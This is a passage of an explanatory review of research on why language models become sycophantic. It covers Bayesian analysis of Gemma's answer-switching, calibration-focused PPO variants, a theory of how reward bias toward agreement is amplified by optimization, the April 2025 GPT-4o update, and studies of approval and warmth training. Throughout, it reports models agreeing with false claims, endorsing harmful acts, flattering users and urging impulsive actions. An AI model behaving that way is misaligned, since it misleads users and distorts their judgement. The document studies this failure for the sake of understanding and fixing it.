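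When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer ended up 21 points too high. Simple copying does not explain this, because in an easier task, Gemma changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its correct answer with a wrong one.

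To judge whether Gemma overreacted to disagreement, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the model gives its first answer an 80% chance of being right, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. The first answer's chance should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The ideal reasoner loses 17 points of confidence and keeps the answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A drop that large would leave 37% in this example, and the model would switch. When Gemma could see its answer, opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect, but seeing the answer added about 21 points. That would leave roughly 67%, enough to keep the answer. These results are approximate because they apply averages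 to a single case, but they show how overconfidence can hide an overreaction to criticism.

The overreaction is clearest when the adviser's input is barely useful. On a two-option question, an ideal reasoner keeps its answer whenever its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma kept that answer more than half the time only if its confidence was well above the adviser's accuracy.

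| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence an ideal reasoner needs to keep its answer | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so its disagreement is no evidence that the model's answer is wrong. The first row is therefore this experiment's closest match to user pressure, although the model also switched some answers without any advice because it samples its answers at random.

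When Gemma could see its first answer, as it would in an ordinary conversation, its confidence after opposing advice was still 8.6 points too high on average, so the "underconfidence under criticism" in the title strictly applies only when the first answer was hidden. The 39.2% is not a sycophancy rate, because it includes questions that Gemma first got wrong and advisers whose stated accuracy was as high as 100%, whom it was right to follow. An adviser with a stated accuracy also differs from a user who insists. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B also stuck to their first answers when they could see them and gave opposing advice too much weight, but they did not test what in the models' training causes either behavior.

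A model can confidently say that Australia's capital is Canberra, then confidently say it is Sydney after the user objects. One possible cause is that training rewards both confidence and agreement. In the first reply, there may be no user claim to agree with, so a confident answer does well. After the objection, the model can sound confident without keeping its earlier answer. The reply "You're right, the capital is Sydney" is both confident and agreeable, so it can do well too.

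### Whether better calibration would reduce yielding

Kalai and colleagues propose penalties for wrong answers but report no trial of them. Their arithmetic suggests what might happen under pressure. In the example where opposing advice left the model's first answer with a 37% probability, the other option had 63%, so right-or-wrong grading favors switching to it. With a confidence threshold of 75%, neither option is likely enough, and the best response is "I don't know". If penalties worked this way in training, models would endorse fewer false claims, but a user could still talk them out of a correct answer, so the sycophancy rate would fall further than the underlying problem.

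Leng and colleagues did test two remedies, both of them changes to PPO, a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step in RLHF. One, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

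Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

The results below are for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The last column is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means stated confidence does not help tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

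| Model and training | Calibration error | Accuracy | Correct answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 20.8 points | 71.8% | 0.59 |
| with standard PPO | 17.3 points | 76.4% | 0.58 |
| with PPO-M | 12.1 points | 77.1% | 0.56 |
| with PPO-C | 4.6 points | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 16.3 points | 77.4% | 0.56 |
| with standard PPO | 17.7 points | 77.5% | 0.56 |
| with PPO-M | 11.6 points | 76.3% | 0.53 |
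| with PPO-C | 13.1 points | 75.9% | 0.54 |

Standard PPO lowered Llama's calibration error on these questions, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it harms calibration. The error probably fell because Llama's accuracy rose toward its high stated confidence. Mistral's accuracy hardly changed, and its calibration error rose slightly.

Both remedies reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy, and the models kept most of their gains on two general tests of conversation and instruction-following. But the scores in the last column did not improve, so the models seem to have learned to state lower confidence overall without getting better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

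These evaluations do not measure whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects, and there are reasons to doubt that calibration alone would help. Both remedies use raters' preferences as a substitute for truth. If a reward model gives an above-average score to an answer agreeing that the capital is Sydney, PPO-C increases the reward for stating it confidently. Lower confidence could also make models give in more often, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer more often when its initial confidence was lower. A model's stated confidence differs from the probabilities behind its answer, so a remedy for one may not affect the other. If it does, lowering confidence would help only if it mainly affected the model's wrong answers.

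## How optimization turns a rating bias into more agreement

A reward model that favors agreement affects an assistant only when developers use its scores to train the assistant or to choose among its answers. Shapira and colleagues derive theoretically how much more often the assistant will then agree with a false claim. They start with a fixed reward and a starting policy, meaning the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers before preference training.

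### Reweighting the answers a model already gives

Preference training has two aims that pull against each other: a high reward and a small departure from the starting policy. For a given prompt, the best new policy $\pi$ is the one that maximizes

$$\text{average reward under } \pi \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number $\beta$ is the optimization strength. The larger it is, the less the model loses by drifting. The problem has an exact solution:

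$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Optimization multiplies the old probability of each answer $y$ by a weight, $e^{\beta r(y)}$, that grows with the answer's reward. It then divides by the average weight, $Z$, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the starting policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Agreeing earns a reward of 1.0, correcting earns 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2. The weights are then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for agreement and $e^1 \approx 2.72$ for correction, and the new rate of agreement is

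$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54$$

The rate stops at 54% because of the penalty for drifting. Agreeing every time would bring a reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.60, for a net of 0.40. Staying at 30% gives a net of 0.65. At 54%, the reward is 0.77 and the penalty is 0.06, so the net is 0.71, the highest of any rate.

Shapira and colleagues' central theorem expresses the change as a covariance:

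$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

$A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones. When every answer either agrees or corrects, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two average weights, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72), or 0.98. Dividing by $Z$, which is 4.12, gives the 24-point rise in agreement.

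When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta \times p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

Under weak optimization, then, the sign of the reward gap settles whether agreement rises or falls.

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why firm knowledge protects a model. With the same rewards and the same $\beta$, a model that starts at 1% agreement ends at 2.7%. But this protection requires the model to rarely agree even after the user states the false claim. A model may answer "Canberra" 99% of the time when nobody suggests otherwise and still agree 30% of the time once the user says Sydney, and optimization then raises its agreement to 54%. The protection is also limited because optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72 in both cases. At a $\beta$ of about 9.2, even the model that started at 1% would agree half the time.

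This formula isn't specific to sycophancy. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, an economic analysis of when to build preferences into training, Gans (2026) describes RLHF as the same kind of exponential reweighting. Gans concludes that it improves answers when the reward is aligned with their true quality and can amplify the reward's errors when it isn't. On prompts where correction scores higher than agreement, the process that raised agreement to 54% would reduce it.

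### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the assistant any further. In best-of-N selection, they sample N answers, score them all and return the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this too reweights the starting policy. If an answer scores at least as high as a share $U$ of the answers the policy could give, selection multiplies its probability by

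$$N \times U^{N-1}$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of four samples makes the best answer four times as likely, a median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 25th percentile a sixteenth as likely.

In the Sydney example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so a correction is selected only if all four samples are corrections. The chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%. If agreement started at 1%, four samples would raise it to only 4%, but 64 would raise it to 47%.

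Selection depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If agreeing answers scored just 0.01 above corrections, choosing the best of four would still produce 76% agreement, while training at a $\beta$ of 2 would raise agreement only from 30% to 30.4%. A slight but consistent preference among raters can therefore greatly increase agreement when developers use the reward model to choose among answers.

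### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimization can enlarge a bias in the reward, but it doesn't create one. To trace the bias back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a rating-bias statistic. It uses only pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, since comparisons within either group do not show which group raters prefer. For each pair, $P$ is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer, and the statistic is

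$$B = \text{average of } \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, $B$ equals the reward gap.

Because of the logarithm, a majority for agreement is not enough to make the gap positive. In the earlier example, one absurd answer outweighed nine plausible ones. Near-unanimous choices count so heavily that a single pair in which 1% of raters choose agreement outweighs eleven pairs in which 60% do.

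A positive $B$ is a preference for whatever the user thinks, so it can be positive for two users who hold opposite views. Raters might favor "yes, it's Sydney" for one user and "yes, it's Melbourne" for another. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from a dataset that covers both sides of an issue, so balancing the opinions in the data would not remove this bias.

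Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which case $B$ and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers and two corrections. One agreeing answer beats correction D 98% of the time, D beats correction C 94% of the time, and C beats that agreeing answer 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, because they form a cycle. In this example, $B$ is +0.32, but the best-fitting scores give a reward gap of −0.07.

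They also prove how large $B$ must be to guarantee a positive gap even when the reward model fits poorly. Suppose all the true and predicted preferences lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. Any $B$ above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to about 56% of raters choosing agreement on every pair. If preferences can be as lopsided as 1% or 99%, the same average error raises the requirement to 2.0, or about 88% of raters, so the guarantee is useful only when raters are rarely near unanimous.

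### When the average reward misleads

The reward gap reliably predicts the direction of change only while optimization is weak. As $\beta$ grows, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and these can differ from the average answer. The table below shows three invented cases, each starting from 30% agreement.

| Rewards | Reward gap | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement 1.0, correction 0.5 | +0.50 | 32% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
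| Agreement usually 0.41 but −4.6 for one answer in ten, correction 0 | −0.09 | 30% | 37% | 47% | 72% |
| Agreement 1, correction usually 0 but 4 for one answer in ten | +0.60 | 32% | 15% | 1% | 59% |

A reward model can favor correction on average and still train a model to agree more. In the middle row, corrections have the higher average score only because one in ten agreeing answers is absurd. Optimization quickly makes the absurd answers rare, and the remaining plausible ones score higher than the corrections. The negative gap reduces agreement only when $\beta$ is below about 0.1, and the reduction is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

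The bottom row follows a counterexample in the paper. Most corrections score badly, but one in ten scores very well. Stronger training shifts the model toward these high-scoring corrections and nearly eliminates agreement. Selecting the best of only four samples often yields an agreeing answer, because the four often include no high-scoring correction.

Given these cases, the 30% to 40% of prompts with a positive gap are only those on which weak optimization would increase agreement. The share could be higher or lower under the stronger optimization that developers use. This may matter in practice, because Shapira and colleagues found that the score distributions for three randomly chosen prompts were skewed to varying degrees, so the averages alone do not describe the top-scoring responses.

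Reward overoptimization is training that keeps raising a model's reward after the quality the reward stands for has stopped improving or begun to decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Later mathematical work, summarized by Maier and colleagues, adds a benign form of Goodhart's law to the weak and strong forms that El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguished. In the benign form, extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, and optimization stays useful. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so they do not show which form applies to a given reward model. But they support the table's lesson that the best-scoring answers matter more than the average ones.

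The top and middle rows also correspond to different variants of Goodhart's law. The top row corresponds to the regressional variant, because agreement adds to the reward at every level of optimization. The middle row is closer to the extremal variant, because reward is higher for correction on average but higher for agreement among the high-scoring answers that optimization reaches.

### Does the reward gap predict behavior?

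To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues divided their prompts by whether the reward gap was positive or negative. They had measured the gaps on answers written under instructions either to support the user or to be accurate. They then sampled N ordinary answers to each prompt from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had been through SFT, and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest. The sycophancy rate was the share of prompts on which this answer agreed with the user.

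As N increased, selection by the reward model raised the sycophancy rate on the prompts with a positive gap and lowered it on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts.

This result is partly expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the winners. If it gave higher scores to one model's agreeing answers, it would probably do the same with another's. But if the measured gap had come entirely from the style of the instructed answers, it might not have carried over to ordinary ones, so the result is some evidence that the gap reflects agreement itself.

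Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama model with a publicly released version that had been trained further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version had a higher sycophancy rate over the full set of prompts. PPO training is closer to what developers do, but this result is weaker evidence for the theory because the reward used in that training may not resemble the reward models whose gaps the researchers measured.

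A positive gap on a minority of prompts does not by itself predict an overall rise in agreement. Suppose 35 of 100 prompts have a gap of +0.5, the other 65 have a gap of −0.5, and the model starts at 30% agreement on all of them. With a $\beta$ of 2, agreement rises to 54% on the 35 and falls to 14% on the 65, so the overall rate drops slightly to 28%. For the overall rate to rise, the gaps must be larger on the prompts where the reward favors agreement, or the model must start with less agreement on the rest. If it starts at 5% on the 65, agreement there has little room to fall, and the overall rate rises from 14% to 20%. The increase seen after PPO is therefore consistent with the theory, but the share of positive gaps doesn't explain it.

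### How far the idealizations matter

The theory of the rating-bias statistic assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Maier and colleagues' general analysis of training errors helps show what can go wrong when these assumptions fail. They distinguish errors caused by finite data from those caused by a model's limited capacity or incomplete optimization, and consider the finite-data errors more consequential because finite data change the objective itself. A reward model trained on too few examples of mistaken users might learn that agreement is generally good, and so have a positive gap on prompts where raters would have preferred correction. It might also miss a bias toward agreement that the raters do have.

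The reweighting formula also assumes exact optimization. Real training only approximates this and often stops early, so the model may never reach the result the formula predicts. Best-of-N selection doesn't need this assumption because its formula describes the sampling process exactly. It therefore provides a cleaner test of the theory, though it doesn't test training.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights to answer all of them. Training that rewards agreement about an obscure poem could therefore make the model more agreeable about capital cities, where it was almost never wrong before, and so weaken the protection that firm knowledge provides. Rewarding corrections on some topics could also make the model firmer on others. The covariance theorem doesn't cover these spillovers, which could be large.

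Using the reward gap also assumes that each answer either agrees or corrects. Many do neither, for example "Sydney is certainly the most famous Australian city, and many people think of it as the capital." Suppose a model starts with 20% agreement, 10% evasions and 70% corrections, and raters give evasions a reward of 1.0 and everything else 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 2, evasions grow to 23% and agreement falls to 17%. Researchers who count evasions as agreement would report that agreement rose from 30% to 40%, while those who count them as corrections would report that it fell from 20% to 17%. The covariance theorem allows partial agreement, so the problem is more in the measurement than in the mathematics. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality and soft endorsement are hard to tell apart, which also matters for the penalty on agreement that they derive from the theory.

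### A rival account: learning the wrong lesson from approval

Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes that training responds correctly to the reward, even when the reward is wrong. Xu and colleagues drop that assumption in "Epistemic Traps". In their model, an assistant can keep agreeing with false claims even though corrections earn more approval, because it misunderstands what people approve of.

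The assistant chooses between agreeing with the user and correcting them. People approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of correction with probability $p_H$. A well-informed learner would estimate the two probabilities separately and choose the response with the higher one. Xu and colleagues' learner estimates only $\theta$, the probability that people approve of agreement, and assumes that the probability for correction is $1 - \theta$, so raising one estimate lowers the other.

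The learner then fits $\theta$ to its experience. If it agrees a share $s$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta = s\,p_S + (1-s)(1-p_H)$$

and it prefers agreement whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5.

Suppose people approve of 70% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. A learner that always agrees arrives at a $\theta$ of 0.7 and so estimates that corrections would succeed only 30% of the time. It keeps agreeing, so it gets no data that would correct this estimate. A learner that always corrects arrives at 0.2 and keeps correcting. A learner that agrees more than 60% of the time moves toward always agreeing, and one that agrees less often than that moves toward always correcting. A learner that agrees 90% of the time and corrects 10% of the time still arrives at 0.65, so it also moves toward always agreeing.

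| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Learner with a single scale | Learner with separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 20% | 60% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 70% | 80% | Either, depending on where it starts | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Alternates | Corrects |

With a single scale, correction is the only stable outcome if it is approved more than half the time and agreement is approved less than half the time. Rewarding correction more than agreement is not enough. Xu and colleagues describe the same mechanism in hallucination as a Goodhart-style failure, but that description doesn't fit the third row well, because there the right answer earns more approval, which is the proxy, and the learner fails to maximize it.

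Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models responded to users' factual errors over 50 rounds, and each response had a set probability of winning a reward. The prompt included the 10 most recent results. The researchers tried a grid of 100 combinations of two reward probabilities and ran each combination 10 times.

When correction was usually rewarded and agreement usually was not, the models hardly ever agreed with the errors. When the rewards were reversed, they nearly always agreed. When both were usually rewarded, the rate of agreement varied widely, which Xu and colleagues interpret as learners settling into different habits. When both usually went unrewarded, the models switched most often between the two.

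These results fit the theory, but they also fit simpler explanations. The conditions in which both responses usually brought a reward include many in which agreement brought more reward, so a learner with accurate beliefs would also agree in some and correct the user in others. Ten results are too few to tell an 80% chance from a 70% one, and a learner could settle on the worse option through bad luck. The switching is more distinctive, but a habit of repeating whatever just worked and dropping whatever just failed would also produce it. The experiment also didn't update any model's weights. It tested how models respond to a record of rewards in the prompt, and preference training may work differently.

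How much the two accounts differ depends on what counts as approval. If a rater always chooses between one agreeing answer and one correction, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the single scale is accurate and the trap disappears. The trap can arise when people judge each answer by itself, as with a thumbs-up button, because they may approve of both.

Ratings of this kind would also allow a direct test. Lenient users might approve of 70% of agreeing answers and 90% of corrections, while strict users might approve of 20% and 40%. If the reward is simply the approval rate, agreeing earns 0.2 less than correcting in both groups. Shapira and colleagues' formula therefore gives the same result for both, because a constant added to every reward cancels out. Xu and colleagues' learner could settle into permanent agreement with the lenient users but would keep switching between agreeing and correcting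 with the strict ones.

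## Where helpfulness and truthfulness conflict

When the reward gap is positive, agreeing with a false claim gets a higher reward than correcting it. This may be because helpfulness and truthfulness are separate goals, so an assistant sometimes has to give up some of one for more of the other. Or the goals may agree and only the measure is flawed, because developers collect approval from people who can't yet tell whether an answer was good. Developers can replace a bad measure, but if the goals conflict, someone has to decide which one takes priority.

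### Goals or measures

The argument for a real conflict is that people want more than information. Someone who has just lost a job and says "they'd been planning it for years" may want comfort more than a review of the evidence. People regularly soften difficult truths and tell white lies to preserve a relationship, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) note in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. If comfort is part of help, an answer that comforts by agreeing is helpful in that respect, and a better measure of helpfulness would record the trade-off more accurately but not remove it.

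The argument that helpfulness and truthfulness don't conflict starts from what the user is trying to do. A person who says that Sydney is Australia's capital presumably wants to know what the capital is. If the model agrees and they then fly to Sydney to see Parliament House, the answer was unhelpful by their own standards, and any thumbs-up they gave it was a mistake. A model can also comfort someone who lost their job without agreeing that they were the victim of a plot.

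Users' feelings once they learn that their claim was false would help show whether helpfulness and truthfulness really conflict. The goals conflict if users still prefer the answer that agreed with them. If they wish the model had corrected them, their original rating was wrong. Hardly anyone would want to stay misinformed about a capital city, so for sycophancy in the narrow sense, the main problem is probably how helpfulness is measured. That is much less clear for conversations about quarrels or grief.

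### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Most of this is sycophancy in a sense wider than agreeing with false claims, and neither of OpenAI's two postmortems reports how often the model endorsed such claims.

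OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

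An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, user feedback scores agreement 0.8 points above corrections, and feedback has a weight of $w$ in the total. The combined reward gap is

$$0.8w - 0.5(1 - w)$$

At a weight of 20%, the gap is −0.24 and training favors correction. If one change raises the weight to 30%, the gap is −0.11 and training still favors correction. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 40% and the gap to +0.02, so training now favors agreement. Testing each change alone would not have revealed this reversal, because either one by itself leaves training favoring correction.

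Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. The update is the closest public case, because ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own prompts. But it isn't a controlled test, since OpenAI changed several things together and published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. OpenAI itself says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

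OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat, looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The expert testers' hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it either, though some testers said the model felt slightly off and some worried about its tone. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on that trial despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

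The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are closely related to the signal that the update had just added to training. If training had made answers more pleasing but no better, these measures would still have improved. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval.

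By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics look good.

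OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter postmortem, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term ratings would help with a user who flies to the wrong city, since that user discovers the mistake. They would help less with a user whose false belief is never tested, since that user may stay satisfied with the answer for years.

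### Why people like approval

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied both how often models approve of users' conduct and what that approval does to people. They tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. (The corresponding human figure for the forum posts is 0%, but only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict.)

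The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a phrase which the news site The Decoder repeated. Read literally, the phrase understates the result. Humans endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of the advice cases, so a 49% increase would put the models at about 58%. In the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the models' rates range from 77.2% to 94.3% and average 87.4%. That average is more than twice the human rate and 48 percentage points above it. Pooling all the models' replies instead of averaging their rates gives a difference of 49 points, which may be why the published paper uses both numbers.

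These rates also leave out every reply that took no explicit stance. For the advice requests, that excluded 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's action in 39% of all its replies, compared with 12% for humans and 11% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Most of the models still approve more readily than people, but the gap is narrower than in the main figures.

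The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real past conflict over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove of their conduct. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

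| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the average ratings of people who received approval with those of people who received disapproval. In the live chat, they correspond to about 1.0 points on the scale for being right and 0.5 points on the scale for repair. Participants were also less likely to apologize or admit fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute after approval (50%) than after disapproval (75%).

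Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the approving model again and trusted it more. A developer who optimized for these ratings would get a more approving model, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The disapproving model in the live chat had instructions to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user told it. Some of the difference in repair may therefore come from condemnation making people more apologetic, and some of the preference for the agreeing model may come from a dislike of being condemned. The researchers also did not know who was at fault in the real conflicts, and had deliberately chosen ambiguous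 kinds of dispute, so some participants who declined to apologize may have owed no apology.

Many participants may not have recognized the approving model's flattery, so their ratings don't prove that people want flattery or that helping them conflicts with telling them the truth. Some called the approving model "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint, participants mentioned objectivity about equally often in their written reflections on the approving model (7%) and the disapproving one (8%). After the live chat, the researchers told participants that the model's stance had been set in advance. Asking them to rate the model again at that point would have come close to directly testing whether they still preferred the approving model once they knew this.

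### What happens when developers train for warmth

In the experiment that varied tone, the model's verdict affected how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly style had no detectable effect on either. A reply can therefore be warm without being sycophantic, though it may still be difficult to train a model to write such replies.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and published the final results as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, instructing it to sound like a close, supportive friend and leave the facts unchanged. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies with SFT and compared it with its original version.

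| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35% on these tests, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points for this increase, well above the average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also said they were sad, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

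When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already 6.8 points on questions with no false belief and no emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 points depend on the user stating a false belief. Warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general and somewhat more sycophantic.

The models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Lost knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. Shorter answers explain little of the effect, which was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without training them, also raised errors, though less consistently. The increase was as high as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

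The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models' rates. This makes it unlikely that the conversations or the training process caused all of the warm models' extra errors. The check doesn't completely separate the effect of warmth from that of the data, because old ChatGPT replies might make a model less accurate while a terse style makes it more accurate, and the two effects could cancel out.

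*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) makes this objection and adds the missing control, a model trained on the same data with no change of tone. It also argues that warmth should be studied separately in prompting, SFT and reinforcement learning. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes it easier for users to get harmful material from models, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change on their safety test. Cheung and Yang ask whether the way developers build the data is to blame, and train models on conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies. If warm replies in ordinary data mostly follow reasonable requests from pleasant users, a model might learn to be warm and compliant together, and examples of warmth toward difficult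 users could help separate the two.

The warmth experiment doesn't fit either side of the argument about goals and measures very well. Its training data contained no ratings, and the rewriting instructions demanded accuracy, so that training involved no faulty approval signal. (The rewriter may have introduced some errors, since the researchers checked only a small sample.) The goals didn't conflict either, because a warm and correct reply was available for every question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often occurs alongside a reluctance to contradict people, and a model trained to use the language may pick up the reluctance too. The models may have lacked practice in separating the two. That would be a failure of generalization, which developers could in principle correct without giving up either goal.

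### When the user may be right

A model that never changed its answer would have a sycophancy rate of zero, but it would also ignore every user who had caught a real mistake. Users often have information that a model lacks, such as what an error message on their screen says or what happened last week, so even an unsupported claim can be evidence.

How much a claim should count follows from Bayes' rule, which Kumaran and colleagues used to judge Gemma. As in the earlier example with an adviser, a model that is 80% sure of one of two answers should keep it, at 63%, when a user who is right 70% of the time picks the other. If the user is right 90% of the time, the chance that the model's answer is correct becomes

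$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

and the model should switch. But even that user shouldn't talk a model out of "Canberra" if the model is justifiably 99% sure, because the chance that it is right would only fall to 92%.

The rule assumes that the user's errors are independent of the model's. If both picked up the same popular misconception, their agreement would mean little. The rule also assumes that a claim counts only once, however often the user repeats it. If the user who is right 70% of the time repeated the claim, a model that treated the repetition as a second, independent opinion would lower its confidence from 63% to 42% and switch to the user's answer. After four repetitions its confidence would be down to 5%, although the repetitions added only pressure to the evidence from the user's first statement.

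The main weakness of this approach is that a model can rarely verify how reliable a user is, since anyone can type "I'm a doctor". When a user disagrees, the model can take a middle course by keeping its answer, expressing less confidence in it, and explaining what evidence would change it.

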